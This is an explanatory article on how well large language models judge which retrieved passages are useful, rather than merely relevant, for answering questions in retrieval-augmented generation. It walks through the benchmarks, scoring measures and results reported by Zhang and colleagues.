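# Are large language models good judges of how useful a passage is for answering a question?

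## What makes a passage useful rather than merely relevant?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds passages related to a question and gives them to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to use in its answer. Without these passages, the model has only what it learned in training, which may be outdated or incomplete, and it may produce a fluent answer that no evidence supports. The model can base its answer on the passages, and the reader can check the answer against them.

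To answer questions from a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia, a system first splits the documents into short passages and indexes them. When a question arrives, a search program (the retriever) finds the passages that match it best. Many retrievers now compare lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text instead of comparing its words, a technique called dense retrieval. Software then puts the question and the top passages into a single prompt, and a language model writes an answer. Many systems add a step between search and answer, in which a language model reads the retrieved passages and selects which ones to keep.

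Zhang, de Rijke and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good at Utility Judgments?*, tested how much different passages helped ChatGPT answer questions that people had typed into Google. (The model was gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, which dates from late 2023 and has long since been superseded.) With no passages, 42.5% of its answers matched the reference answer exactly. With ten passages that a good retriever had picked for each question from 21 million Wikipedia passages, 46.5% did, a gain of four points. With only the gold passage, which human annotators had marked as containing the answer, 66.4% did, a gain of about 24 points over no passages.

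Better selection might not have closed that whole gap, because for some questions the ten passages may not have included a gold one. But a model can also answer wrongly with the gold passage in the prompt, as one of their cases shows. The question was when Britain's "right to buy" scheme for council housing started. The gold passage mentions that Margaret Thatcher became Prime Minister in May 1979 and that the law came with the Housing Act 1980. ChatGPT correctly answered 1980 from that passage alone. It answered 1979 in a second run, when the prompt also included a passage about the Conservative manifesto of 1974 and a doctored copy of the gold passage in which the law was named the "Housing Act Gibraltar". This is a single case that the researchers picked, but all three passages were about the right to buy, so a filter that checked only the subject would have kept them all.

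### Relevance and utility

A passage is *relevant* if it is about the subject of the question, and *useful* (or has *utility*) if it helps to produce a correct answer.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with the question "Why do leaves change color?" and three passages. One passage says that leaves turn red, orange and yellow in autumn. Another explains that trees stop making chlorophyll as sunlight weakens, and that the chlorophyll breaks down and exposes other pigments. The last describes the changing leaves as a beautiful sight that attracts tourists. All three are on topic, but only the chlorophyll passage gives the cause. The tourist passage begins with the words "Leaf color change", so a search program that matches words could rank it first.

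A passage's usefulness depends on both the passage and the question. The passage about autumn would be useful if the question were *when* leaves change colour.

The distinction is much older than language models. *Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial partly by the same researchers, traces it to William Cooper, who in 1971 distinguished whether information pertains to the subject of a query from what it is worth to the person asking. Cooper is usually cited for the distinction, but he was probably not the first to make it. Saracevic (2007), in a long literature review, credits Brian Vickery, who in 1959 distinguished relevance to a subject from what he called user relevance. Mizzaro (1997), in *Relevance*, lists several more versions from the 1960s and dates Cooper's explicit contrast between relevance and utility to two papers of 1973.

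What Cooper certainly offered in 1971 was a definition of relevance in terms of logic. In Mizzaro's summary, a sentence *s* is relevant to a statement *r* if *s* belongs to some minimal set of premises from which *r*, or the denial of *r*, follows. In symbols, for the case where *r* itself follows, there must be a set M such that

s ∈ M,  M ⊨ r,  and  M without s ⊭ r,

where ⊨ stands for "entails". A document is relevant if at least one of its sentences is. Take the question whether Mont Blanc is higher than Ben Nevis. A sentence with the height of Mont Blanc and another with the height of Ben Nevis together settle it, and neither does so without the other, so both are relevant. A sentence about how many walkers climb Ben Nevis is not, because the conclusion follows just as well without it.

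This is a stricter test than being on topic, though Mizzaro classes it as topicality, and the tourist passage would fail it. Cooper's "relevance" is fairly close to what RAG researchers now call utility. His "utility" was much broader and included a document's accuracy, credibility and recency, who wrote it and where it appeared, because he was thinking of a person with a purpose. The terms have since changed meaning, so applying the modern definitions to older papers can mislead.

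Information scientists also disagreed about whether a useful document has to be on topic. Saracevic describes a nested scheme by Dagobert Soergel that requires this. A document is topically relevant if it can help to answer the question, pertinent if the user can also understand and use it, and has utility only if it also gives the user new information. Other researchers held that people find uses for documents that matching by subject would miss. Saracevic gives the example of Don Swanson and Neil Smalheiser, who connected separate areas of the medical literature and derived links between phenomena that nobody had related before. Clinical tests later confirmed some of these links.

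The same thing happens in question answering. Suppose someone asks where the director of *Jaws* was born. A passage about Steven Spielberg's childhood in Ohio may mention neither the film nor the word "director", but it is useful if another passage identifies Spielberg as the director. Judged against the question on its own, the childhood passage seems unrelated. Cooper's minimal set of premises handles this case because it treats passages as useful together.

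Soergel's requirement that information be new also applies to language models. A passage that repeats information a model already has may add nothing, so the same passage can be useful to one model and useless to another.

For most of the history of search, though, engineers worked on relevance. Zhang, Tang and colleagues give a practical reason. Usefulness depends on the user's situation and task, which a search engine cannot observe, whereas an annotator can judge whether a query and a document share a subject. Web search companies estimated usefulness indirectly, from clicks and time spent on a page. Academic research, especially on dense retrieval, mostly kept using topical labels.

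In RAG, a language model reads the passages and the person sees only the finished answer, so a passage is useful if it makes the answer better. This is easier to measure than usefulness to human readers was, because a researcher who knows the right answer can run the model with and without a passage and compare the results.

A working system doesn't have the right answer in advance, so it must guess from the question and the passages alone which passages will help. Language models are natural candidates for this task because, by 2023, several groups had found them very good at ranking passages by relevance. But a model that judges relevance well may still judge utility poorly. It could rank every passage about leaves above every passage about tree bark and still put the passage about tourists above the one about chlorophyll. Ranking passages well by relevance doesn't show whether models make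 this kind of mistake, how often they make it, or whether it harms the answers.

### Three ways to ask

Zhang and colleagues asked their models the question in three forms, which differ in how much of the candidate list the prompt includes.

In the *pointwise* form, each prompt contains the question and a single passage, and the model answers yes or no to whether the passage is useful for answering the question. Ten passages therefore take ten calls, and the model judges each one without seeing the others. The selection is every passage that gets a yes, which can be anywhere from none to all ten.

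In the *pairwise* form, the model compares two passages and picks the more useful one. A list of N passages contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so ten passages take 45 calls. The comparisons rank the whole list but don't give a cut-off between useful and useless passages, so one passage will rank first even if all ten are useless.

In the *listwise* form, the model gets the question and all ten passages in one prompt, so one call is enough. The model either selects the useful passages (*listwise-set*) or ranks all ten by usefulness (*listwise-rank*).

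| Form | Passages in each prompt | Calls for ten passages | Passages processed in total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 1 | 10 | 10 | a subset |
| Pairwise | 2 | 45 | 90 | a ranking |
| Listwise-set | 10 | 1 | 10 | a subset |
| Listwise-rank | 10 | 1 | 10 | a ranking |

Pointwise and listwise prompts make different numbers of calls, but both put each passage through the model once, so they process the same amount of passage text. With ten passages, pairwise prompts compare each passage with the nine others, so the model processes it nine times. A hundred passages make 4,950 pairs, and Zhang and colleagues consider the pairwise form too expensive for real use even with ten. Listwise prompts require the whole list to fit in the model's context window. However, only they show the model every candidate together, so that it could notice, for instance, that one passage contradicts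 all the rest.

### How to score a judgement

Researchers usually score judgments of usefulness against gold passages. The measures below count a gold passage as useful and any other passage in the list as not useful, so the scores depend on how researchers put the list together.

The standard measures for a subset are precision and recall. Saracevic recounts that they were proposed in 1955 as "relevance" and "recall", and that "relevance" later became "precision" because the original name caused so much confusion.

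precision = gold passages selected ÷ all passages selected

recall = gold passages selected ÷ all gold passages in the list

Either one is easy to push up at the expense of the other. A model that selects everything has perfect recall, and a model that selects only the one passage it is surest of will often have high precision. F1 combines the two in a way that keeps the result near the lower of them:

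F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

These measures take no account of order, as *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, a section of a textbook that Cambridge University Press published in 2008, points out. For rankings there are others. The reciprocal rank of a list is 1 divided by the position of the first gold passage, so 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of this over all Q questions in a test, where r₁ to r_Q are the positions of the first gold passage in each list:

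MRR = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_Q) ÷ Q

It ignores every gold passage after the first. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG@k, takes all the gold passages in the top *k* places into account and gives less credit for those further down. Each place *m* has a gain g(m). In the textbook's version the gain is 2 to the power of the passage's grade, minus 1, which allows for several grades of relevance. With only two grades, 1 for gold and 0 for the rest, the gain is simply 1 or 0. The gains then shrink with the logarithm of the position:

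DCG@k = g(1)/log₂2 + g(2)/log₂3 + … + g(k)/log₂(k + 1)

NDCG@k = DCG@k ÷ the DCG@k of the best possible order

A perfect ranking scores 1. The published figure is again an average over questions, and papers commonly print it as a percentage, as they do the other measures. When passages have only two possible grades, NDCG@1 is the share of questions for which a gold passage came first.

In an invented example, a model receives a listwise-set prompt with ten candidate passages for the question of why leaves change colour. Two are gold: passage 3, on the breakdown of chlorophyll, and passage 8, on the source of the red pigment. The model selects passages 3, 5 (the one about tourists) and 6. One of its three choices is gold, so precision is 1/3, or 0.33. It found one of the two gold passages, so recall is 1/2, or 0.5. F1 is 2 × 0.33 × 0.5 ÷ 0.83, or 0.40.

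Given a listwise-rank prompt, the same model returns the order 5, 3, 6, 1, 8, 2, 10, 4, 9, 7.

| Place | Passage | Gold? | Weight, 1/log₂(place + 1) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | no | 1.000 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | yes | 0.631 | 0.631 |
| 3 | 6 | no | 0.500 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | no | 0.431 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | yes | 0.387 | 0.387 |

The first gold passage is in second place, so the reciprocal rank is 0.50. NDCG@1 is 0 because the passage about tourists, which is not gold, is in first place. DCG@5 is 0.631 + 0.387 = 1.018. The best possible order would put the two gold passages in places 1 and 2, for a DCG@5 of 1 + 0.631 = 1.631, so NDCG@5 is 1.018 ÷ 1.631, or 0.62.

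If the model had put passage 3 ahead of passage 5 and changed nothing else, the reciprocal rank and NDCG@1 would both have been 1, and NDCG@5 would have risen to 0.85. Precision, recall and F1 would have stayed the same, because the top three would still contain the same passages. If passage 8 had instead dropped from fifth place to last, the reciprocal rank would have stayed at 0.50, but NDCG@5 would have fallen to 0.39.

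These numbers mean little without a baseline that involves no judgement. Randomly shuffling this list puts a gold passage first one time in five, for an average NDCG@1 of 0.20. Answering yes to all ten passages gives a recall of 1, a precision of 0.20 and an F1 of 0.33, which is not far below the 0.40 that the model in the example got by choosing among them.

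## How can one test whether a model picks the useful passages?

A score depends on what the researchers put in the list as well as on the model. If the list about leaves had four gold passages instead of two, a random shuffle would put a gold passage first twice as often. Zhang and colleagues used two kinds of list. For *ground-truth inclusion* (GTI), they assembled ten candidates per question, always including the gold passages, and checked whether the model picked those. For *ground-truth uncertainty* (GTU), they took the ten passages that a retriever ranked highest, whether or not any was gold, and checked the answers that a model wrote from its picks.

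### Building the GTI lists

The questions come from three older collections. Natural Questions (NQ) consists of questions that people typed into Google. For each question, annotators marked a Wikipedia paragraph that answers it (the gold passage) and a short answer, such as a name or a date. For HotpotQA, crowd workers wrote multi-hop questions, which take facts from more than one passage to answer, such as "Where was the director of *Jaws* born?"

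The questions in MSMARCO-QA come from Bing's search logs. Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016) explain in *MS MARCO* that human editors read about ten passages that Bing had found for each question, wrote an answer, and marked the passages they had used. Zhang and colleagues treat the marked passages as gold. They class the collection as "non-factoid" because its answers are sentences, but Bajaj and colleagues found that only 53% of the questions ask for a description. Another 26% ask for a number, and the rest ask for a person, place or other entity.

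| | NQ | HotpotQA | MSMARCO-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,863 | 4,407 | 3,121 |
| Passages in the whole collection | 21 million | 21 million | 8.8 million |
| Gold passages per list | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Counterfactual passages per list | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Highly relevant passages per list | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Weakly relevant passages per list | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

The highly and weakly relevant passages are real search results. For each NQ and HotpotQA question, Zhang and colleagues fetched the top 100 passages. They took the ten highest-ranked passages that didn't contain the answer as highly relevant, and the ten lowest-ranked that didn't contain it as weakly relevant. For MSMARCO-QA, they chose the highly relevant passages from those that the editors had left unmarked. The weakly relevant passages are weak only by comparison, since even the hundredth passage out of 21 million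 is likely to have a good deal in common with the question.

The gold passages go into the list of ten first, and the three other kinds share the remaining places as evenly as possible. If there is one gold passage, each other kind gets three places; if there are two, each gets two, and the last two places go to kinds chosen at random. To compare judgements of relevance with judgements of utility, the researchers shuffled the ten passages and used the same order for both.

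### Making false passages

Counterfactual passages support a wrong answer, and search results don't supply them to order. Zhang and colleagues made them in two ways.

For NQ and HotpotQA, they replaced the answer in the gold passage with something else. This method, called *entity substitution*, comes from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021), which used it to test whether a model answers from the passage it is given or from what it memorised in training. A program sorts the answers in a collection into people, dates, numbers, organisations and places. It then replaces every mention of the right answer in the passage with another answer from the collection. The new answer is of the same type as the old one in *corpus substitution* and of a different type in *type swap substitution*. In one of the paper's examples, the passage says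 that Saint Peter guards the gates of heaven. Corpus substitution replaces him with the fashion designer Mary Quant, and type swap substitution replaces him with the United Nations.

Longpre and colleagues asked people whether the answer fit the passage grammatically, using 80 to 100 examples of each kind. The raters accepted 98% of the original passages, 84% of the corpus substitutions and 16% of the type swaps. The low figure was intentional, because the type swaps were meant to test how models handle nonsense. But Zhang and colleagues made five corpus substitutions and five type swaps per question and drew from the ten at random, so about half of the false passages in their NQ lists should be type swaps. In about one NQ list in twelve, all three false passages should be type swaps. The "Housing Act Gibraltar" passage is a type swap that replaces a year with a place. A model can reject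 it because the sentence makes no sense, without considering whether the passage would be useful.

Corpus substitution can also leave traces. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, give the example of replacing "Washington D.C." with "London" in a sentence that says Washington D.C., the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument. The country and the monument still point to the original. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) still uses the method, drawing replacements of the same type from a bank of 76,953 names, dates and other entities. This rules out passages like the one about Gibraltar, but it still allows the London passage because both names are cities.

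MSMARCO-QA needed another method because the editors' answers are whole sentences, which may not appear in any passage. Here Zhang and colleagues adapted a procedure from Xie and colleagues:

1. They picked an entity in the correct answer that the question doesn't mention and replaced it, five times with one of the same type and five times with one of a different type. This gave ten altered answers.
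2. A language program called DeBERTa-V2, which classifies whether one text supports or contradicts another, compared each altered answer with the correct one. They kept only the contradictions, since changing a detail doesn't always make an answer wrong.
3. ChatGPT wrote up to 100 words of invented evidence for each remaining answer. The prompt told it to be "as realistic as possible".
4. DeBERTa-V2 checked whether the invented evidence supported the altered answer, and they discarded any that didn't.

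The filters may be why MSMARCO-QA lists have only 2.7 counterfactual passages on average when there is room for nearly three. Xie and colleagues had checked by hand the program's verdicts on support in 200 of their own examples and found 99% of them right. That check covers the fourth step but not the second, and a claim that contradicts the reference answer may still be true. Zhang and colleagues print part of one counterfactual passage, for a question about the definition of the paleo diet. The printed part is hard to call false, since it describes a diet of wild game and foraged plants that is high in protein and low in carbohydrate.

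False passages written by ChatGPT are probably harder to judge than those made by entity substitution. When Xie and colleagues gave models a single passage that contradicted what they had learned, the models tended to keep their own answer if the passage came from entity substitution, but readily adopted the wrong answer if ChatGPT had written the whole passage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is one reason their models did worse on MSMARCO-QA, for which ChatGPT wrote the false passages, than on NQ. This is plausible, but they didn't try both methods on the same questions, and the two collections also differ in their retrievers, their kinds of question and how the researchers chose the highly relevant passages. ChatGPT was also one of the five models that judged the passages, and it could have found the ones it wrote easier or harder to judge than the other models did.

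Because of the counterfactual passages, GTI scores partly reflect whether a model can tell true statements from false ones. That ability matters a great deal in a working system, but it isn't the same as being able to tell the chlorophyll passage from the one about tourists. For example, an NQ list might contain four copies of one paragraph, which date a law to 1980, 1985, 1991 and "Gibraltar". A careful reader who had never heard of the law could rule out Gibraltar, but nothing in the other three copies shows which is true. To find the gold passage without guessing, the reader would need to know something about the subject or find a clue elsewhere in the list.

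### What guessing would score

With one gold passage in a shuffled list of ten, the chance that it lands in any given place is 1 in 10. Random NDCG@1 is therefore 10%. For the other two ranking measures, the average is a tenth of the sum of the credits for the first five places:

random NDCG@5 = (1 + 0.631 + 0.500 + 0.431 + 0.387) ÷ 10 = 29.5%

random MRR@5 = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ÷ 10 = 22.8%

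MRR@5 is the mean reciprocal rank with no credit for a gold passage below fifth place.

When a random guesser selects a subset of passages, its F1 depends on how many it picks. Precision averages 10% regardless of the number, but recall rises with every extra pick. One random pick gives an F1 of 10%, five give 16.7%, and all ten give 18.2%. (F1 here is calculated from average precision and average recall, as in the published figures.) Selecting every passage is therefore the best blind strategy, and a model with an F1 below 18% on NQ would have scored higher by doing so.

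The other two collections have more gold passages per list, so guessing pays better.

| Score from guessing | NQ | HotpotQA | MSMARCO-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG@1, random order | 10% | 24% | 11% |
| NDCG@5, random order | 29.5% | about 38% | about 30% |
| MRR@5, random order | 22.8% | about 45% | about 25% |
| F1, everything selected | 18% | 39% | 20% |

The approximate figures depend on how many gold passages each question has, which can't be worked out from the averages. The HotpotQA figures are calculated as if 60% of the questions have two gold passages and the rest have three, and the MSMARCO-QA figures as if 90% have one and the rest have two.

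The same score can thus mean different things on different datasets. An F1 of 40% is barely above the score from guessing on HotpotQA but more than double that score on NQ. Some published scores are no better than guessing. For example, when the small open model Vicuna-7B compared NQ passages in pairs, its rankings got an NDCG@1 of 10.0% and an MRR@5 of 23.4%.

A judge can also beat these levels without being able to identify the useful passage. If it drops only the three weakly relevant passages from an NQ list, it keeps seven, with a precision of 1/7, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 25%. If it also drops the three highly relevant passages, four remain and F1 rises to 40%, even though it can't tell the gold passage from the three false ones.

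### What the GTI lists leave out

Because every GTI list contains a gold passage, a model never has to reject the whole list. Bajaj and colleagues kept questions in the original MS MARCO collection that the retrieved passages couldn't answer, because they thought a model should be able to recognise such cases. In their first task, a model had to return "No Answer Present" when the passages weren't enough. Zhang and colleagues don't invite that response in their prompts. In the pairwise prompt, they ask which of two passages "would contribute more utility", and in the listwise-set prompt, they tell the model to answer from the passages it has selected and then list them. The test therefore doesn't penalise a model that always selects a passage, though in a working system such a model would pass on a useless passage every time the search failed.

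Another problem is that passages without a gold mark may still hold the answer. Bajaj and colleagues call their own marks "incomplete" because the editors didn't have to mark every passage that would have served. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how common this is in the data used to train search systems, where each question comes with gold passages and similar passages that supposedly don't answer it. They had GPT-4o-mini compare the supposed non-answers with the gold passages to find any that were relevant, then had the more accurate GPT-4o check the results.

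| Training set | Questions | Supposed non-answers per question | Questions with at least one that GPT-4o judged relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 485,823 | 25.0 | 326,301 (67%) |
| NQ | 58,568 | 98.5 | 19,199 (33%) |
| HotpotQA | 84,516 | 20.0 | 4,756 (6%) |

(The percentages follow from the counts, but the paper's text gives 56% for MS MARCO, which doesn't match them.) The rates for GTI lists should be lower, because a list contains only about six real search results besides the gold passages. For NQ and HotpotQA, Zhang and colleagues also removed passages that contained the answer, which should fix most of the problem but would miss a passage that gives the answer in other words.

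MSMARCO-QA is the most likely to count useful passages as noise, since its highly relevant passages are just the ones that the editors didn't mark. Even its weakly relevant passages can look useful. Zhang and colleagues print one for the paleo diet question that begins "Eat like a caveman and shed pounds", which they count as noise although it partly defines the diet. A model that picks the gold passage and an equally good unmarked one has made no mistake, but it gets a precision of 50% and an F1 of 67%.

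Removing every passage that contains the answer also removes some that don't help, since search results often mention the right name or date in another context. For the question about the right to buy, that might be a passage about a different law of 1980. A judge has to recognize that such a passage doesn't help, but the NQ and HotpotQA lists never test this with a real search result.

It also allows a shortcut, because only the gold passage in an NQ list should contain the right answer. A model that already knows the answer can look for it and ignore everything else. ChatGPT could answer 42.5% of the NQ questions unaided. If it had found the gold passage for those questions by recognizing the answer, and guessed at random for the rest, its NDCG@1 would have been 0.425 + 0.575 × 0.10, or about 48%. Its actual score was 57.8%. Nothing shows that ChatGPT worked this way, but the score alone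 can't rule out that much of it came from memory.

Finally, ten passages is a short list. Zhang and colleagues chose that number partly because it fitted into the prompts of the models they were testing, and they name it as a limitation. MS MARCO's own ranking task has 1,000 candidates per question. Some of the same researchers used twenty passages for two other collections in a follow-up, *Iterative Utility Judgment Framework via LLMs Inspired by Relevance in Philosophy* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024). They took the top twenty results of BM25, a standard formula for matching words, and replaced the last one with a useful passage if none of the twenty was useful. These lists are closer to the lists a working system handles, but they still always contain a useful passage, and an inserted one starts at the bottom. The researchers also counted a passage as useful if annotators had given it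 the top grade for *relevance*, which blurs the distinction between relevance and usefulness that they were studying. The 2026 version of the follow-up, *An Iterative Utility Judgment Framework Inspired by Philosophical Relevance via LLMs*, still uses the original GTI lists for NQ as its test of utility judgements.

### Marking the answers instead

GTU avoids several of these problems because it doesn't need to know which passages are gold. A retriever supplies its top ten passages, the judging model picks from them, and the same model then answers the question from its picks. For NQ, Zhang and colleagues report how often the answer matches the reference exactly. They also report an F1 score, calculated with the same formula as before but from the words the two texts share instead of from passages. The longer answers in MSMARCO-QA rarely match a reference word for word, so there they use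 ROUGE-L and BLEU, which measure how much two texts overlap in their sequences of words.

An unmarked passage that contains the answer is no longer a problem, because picking it leads to a right answer. A model can also benefit from discarding misleading passages when none of the ten is gold.

The drawback is that each score now depends on the retriever and the answering step as well as the judgement. If the retriever missed the gold passage, the judge can't select it. The model may also answer correctly from memory after a bad selection, or misread a passage that was well chosen. Two different selections that lead to the same answer get the same score. On MSMARCO-QA, a correct answer can also score badly if it is worded differently from the reference answer.

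The baseline for this test is giving the model all ten passages, which takes no judgement. ChatGPT scored 46.5% on NQ that way. It scored 66.4% with only the gold passage, which is the natural ceiling, but a judge may be unable to reach that if the retriever missed some of the gold passages. Zhang and colleagues don't report the score for a random selection of the same size as the judge's, so it is hard to say how much of an improvement over all ten passages comes from choosing well and how much from having less to read.

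### Measuring what helps a particular model

A third design keeps the direct marking of GTI but replaces the human labels. In *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) define the utility of a passage *d* for a model *L* on a question *q* as

u(d; L, q) = Acc(L(q, d)) − Acc(L(q, ∅))

Here L(q, d) is the model's answer when the prompt includes the passage, and L(q, ∅) is its answer with no passage. Acc is 1 if any accepted answer appears somewhere in the response, after software has tidied up the text, and 0 otherwise. A passage is gold for that model if *u* is greater than zero. The researchers set each model's temperature to 0, which removes the deliberate randomness from its answers, and they judge a single answer in each condition. That leaves four possible outcomes:

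| Answer without the passage | Answer with the passage | u | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | 1 | gold |
| right | right | 0 | not gold |
| wrong | wrong | 0 | not gold |
| right | wrong | −1 | not gold |

The passage about the Housing Act 1980 is gold for a model that answers 1979 without any passages and 1980 when given this one. It isn't gold for a model that answers 1980 both times, even though the human annotators' label is the same for both models.

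The resulting benchmark, SpecUBench, has 39,816 questions from six collections.

| Collection | Questions | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | 2,837 | questions typed into Google |
| TriviaQA | 5,359 | trivia questions with evidence from Wikipedia |
| MS MARCO-FQA | 3,199 | the factual questions from MS MARCO |
| HotpotQA | 5,600 | multi-hop questions |
| 2WikiQA | 12,576 | multi-hop questions |
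| FEVER | 10,245 | claims to support or refute |

The MS MARCO answers were sentences, which would have made the test for Acc nearly useless, so the researchers used Qwen3-32B to extract a short answer from each. The candidates for each question are the top twenty passages from the BGE-M3 retriever. The labels cover Llama 3.1-8B and the Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. All four models are open and small by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers switched off Qwen3's option to reason at length before answering.

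These labels need no annotators, but they take a lot of computing. The model must answer each question once without a passage and once with each of the twenty candidates, for a total of about 836,000 answers. Labels made for one model don't apply to another, so testing a new model means generating all the answers again.

The models then judge the twenty candidates, and the researchers score the judgments with F1 or NDCG, as in GTI. The chance level depends on the number of gold passages, which varies with the question and the model. In a shuffled list of twenty, NDCG@5 averages about 15% if one passage is gold and 25% if five are. The researchers compare the models' rankings with the retriever's original order, which is much harder to beat than a shuffle. Its overall NDCG@5 is 51% to 52%, depending on the model.

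SpecUBench also has weaknesses, several of which Zhang, Bi and colleagues discuss. The formula tests one passage at a time, so if neither of the two passages for the question about the director of *Jaws* produces the right answer alone, neither is gold. Nearly half of the questions come from the two multi-hop collections. The researchers reply that a single passage is enough for some multi-hop questions, which is true, but it means that the benchmark covers the easier part of those collections. And when five passages state the same fact, all five are gold, although a model that has read one gains little from the other four.

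The labels are also binary. A passage that turns a right answer into a wrong one has a utility of −1, yet it gets the same label as a harmless passage that changes nothing, so a judge is penalized equally for picking either. This is a serious gap for a system builder worried about false passages, though GTI at least deliberately includes such passages in every list.

Some utility labels will be accidental. Acc only checks whether the right answer appears in the response, so a model that mentions 1980 in order to reject it would get credit. On FEVER, if a claim can only be supported or refuted and the model starts with the wrong verdict, any passage that makes it switch will count as useful, whatever the reason for the switch. Utility in this sense also measures only correctness, so a passage that lets a reader check an answer the model already knew scores zero.

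SpecUBench's most awkward limit is that its scores leave out many questions. It excludes every question with no gold passage among the twenty, so, like GTI, it doesn't score whether a model can reject every passage, although the researchers report separately that models select too much in such cases. It also excludes every question that the model can answer unaided, because passages can't improve an answer that is already right. Llama 3.1-8B answers 75.5% of the 5,359 TriviaQA questions without help, so at most about 1,300 can count towards its score. Qwen3-8B answers 59.2%, which leaves up to about 2,200. The two models are therefore judged on different questions as well as against different labels, so a higher score for one doesn't show that it is the better judge.

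The prompts require a useful passage to offer something new, "not part of your pre-existing knowledge". But the benchmark keeps only questions that the model got wrong on its own, so it hardly tests whether the model can recognise a passage that repeats information it already has.

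## Does asking about usefulness give better choices than asking about relevance?

Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same shuffled GTI lists twice, telling it to choose or rank the passages once by relevance and once by utility. They made this comparison only with listwise prompts and only on ChatGPT.

| Collection | Criterion | Precision | Recall | F1 | NDCG@1 | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
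| NQ | relevance | 36.65 | 73.75 | 48.97 | 39.08 | 67.62 |
| NQ | utility | 57.19 | 73.00 | 64.14 | 57.80 | 77.43 |
| HotpotQA | relevance | 70.02 | 47.45 | 56.56 | 74.54 | 79.67 |
| HotpotQA | utility | 76.83 | 46.54 | 57.97 | 78.28 | 80.29 |
| MSMARCO-QA | relevance | 32.80 | 85.04 | 46.87 | 40.82 | 66.07 |
| MSMARCO-QA | utility | 36.77 | 63.50 | 46.57 | 40.07 | 64.90 |

On NQ, the utility prompt did much better than the relevance prompt. ChatGPT found the gold passage about as often with either prompt but selected fewer useless passages with the utility prompt. Each list has one gold passage, so dividing recall by precision gives a rough estimate of how many passages ChatGPT selected per question, which is 2.0 for relevance and 1.3 for utility. In the rankings, a gold passage came first for 57.80% of questions with the utility prompt and 39.08% with the relevance prompt. The paper reports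 relative gains of 30.98% in F1 and 47.90% in NDCG@1, which equal 15.2 and 18.7 percentage points.

On HotpotQA, the utility prompt raised F1 by only 1.4 points. It raised NDCG@1 by 3.7 points, which is also small, though too large to be chance with 4,407 questions. Recall fell slightly, even though a utility prompt might be expected to help most with multi-hop questions. For example, a passage about Spielberg's childhood looks off topic until one knows that he directed *Jaws*. With either prompt, ChatGPT selected about one and a half passages from lists that had 2.4 gold ones on average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may not have recalled all the evidence that each step of the question needs.

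On MSMARCO-QA, asking about usefulness did not give better choices. ChatGPT selected about one passage fewer per question, but too many of the passages it dropped were gold, so recall fell by over 21 points while precision rose by only four. NDCG@1 also fell, but by less than the sampling error of about 0.9 points on each score. (The printed precision and recall for relevance give an F1 of 47.3, not the printed 46.87, but this doesn't change the conclusion.)

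Zhang and colleagues conclude that well-instructed models can distinguish between relevance and utility. The NQ scores support this because they show that the two prompts clearly led to different choices, but the scores on the other two collections provide little evidence for it.

### The right to buy, passage by passage

In the right-to-buy example, ChatGPT used the relevance prompt to select the three passages from which it wrongly answered 1979. That selection has a precision of 1/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.50. With the utility prompt, it selected only the gold passage, so all three are 1.

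The first selection was not really a mistake as a judgement of relevance. If anything, ChatGPT selected too few passages, because the rules for building the lists imply that this list also had two more altered copies of the gold passage, which were equally on topic.

The false passage may have misled ChatGPT by repeating 1979, a date that was true but irrelevant to the question. The gold passage gives 1979 as the year Thatcher took office, and the altered copy probably does too, because entity substitution changes only the answer. If so, ChatGPT's input contained 1979 twice and 1980 once. The false statement itself didn't cause the wrong answer, since "Gibraltar" is not a date.

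### How much of the gain comes from the criterion?

In the listwise utility prompts, Zhang and colleagues also told ChatGPT to answer the question before selecting or ranking passages. They didn't do this in the relevance prompts, so some of the gain may come from writing the answer rather than from asking about usefulness.

*An Iterative Utility Judgment Framework Inspired by Philosophical Relevance via LLMs* helps to separate the effect of asking about usefulness from the effect of writing an answer. When the same version of ChatGPT selected useful passages from the NQ lists without writing an answer, its F1 was 59.37%, about ten points above the 48.97% for relevance in the 2024 paper. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different papers, and even the utility prompt with an answer scored two points higher in the later one (66.13% against 64.14%). But it suggests that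 asking about usefulness accounts for a good part of the gain in selection.

For ranking, the criterion seems to matter much less. In the later paper, ChatGPT also ranked the NQ lists with RankGPT, a well-known relevance prompt that presents the passages one at a time in a staged conversation. RankGPT does not ask for an answer, yet its NDCG@5 was 77.27%, almost the same as the utility prompt's score in 2024. The starting order of the lists did not make the task easier, since it scored 29.46%, almost exactly the chance level. A different relevance prompt was therefore enough to close a gap of nearly ten points.

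The same paper includes a fairer comparison. The model first drafted an answer in a separate step, then ranked the passages by either relevance or utility, with that answer in the prompt.

| NDCG@5 on the NQ lists | Relevance | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2024 prompts (answer requested for utility only) | 67.62 | 77.43 |
| ChatGPT, drafted answer in both prompts | 84.54 | 85.99 |
| Llama 3-8B, drafted answer in both prompts | 75.46 | 74.36 |

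When both prompts included a drafted answer, asking about utility scored 1.5 points higher than asking about relevance for ChatGPT and 1.1 points lower for Llama 3-8B. Most of the published advantage in ranking therefore probably came from how the prompts were built.

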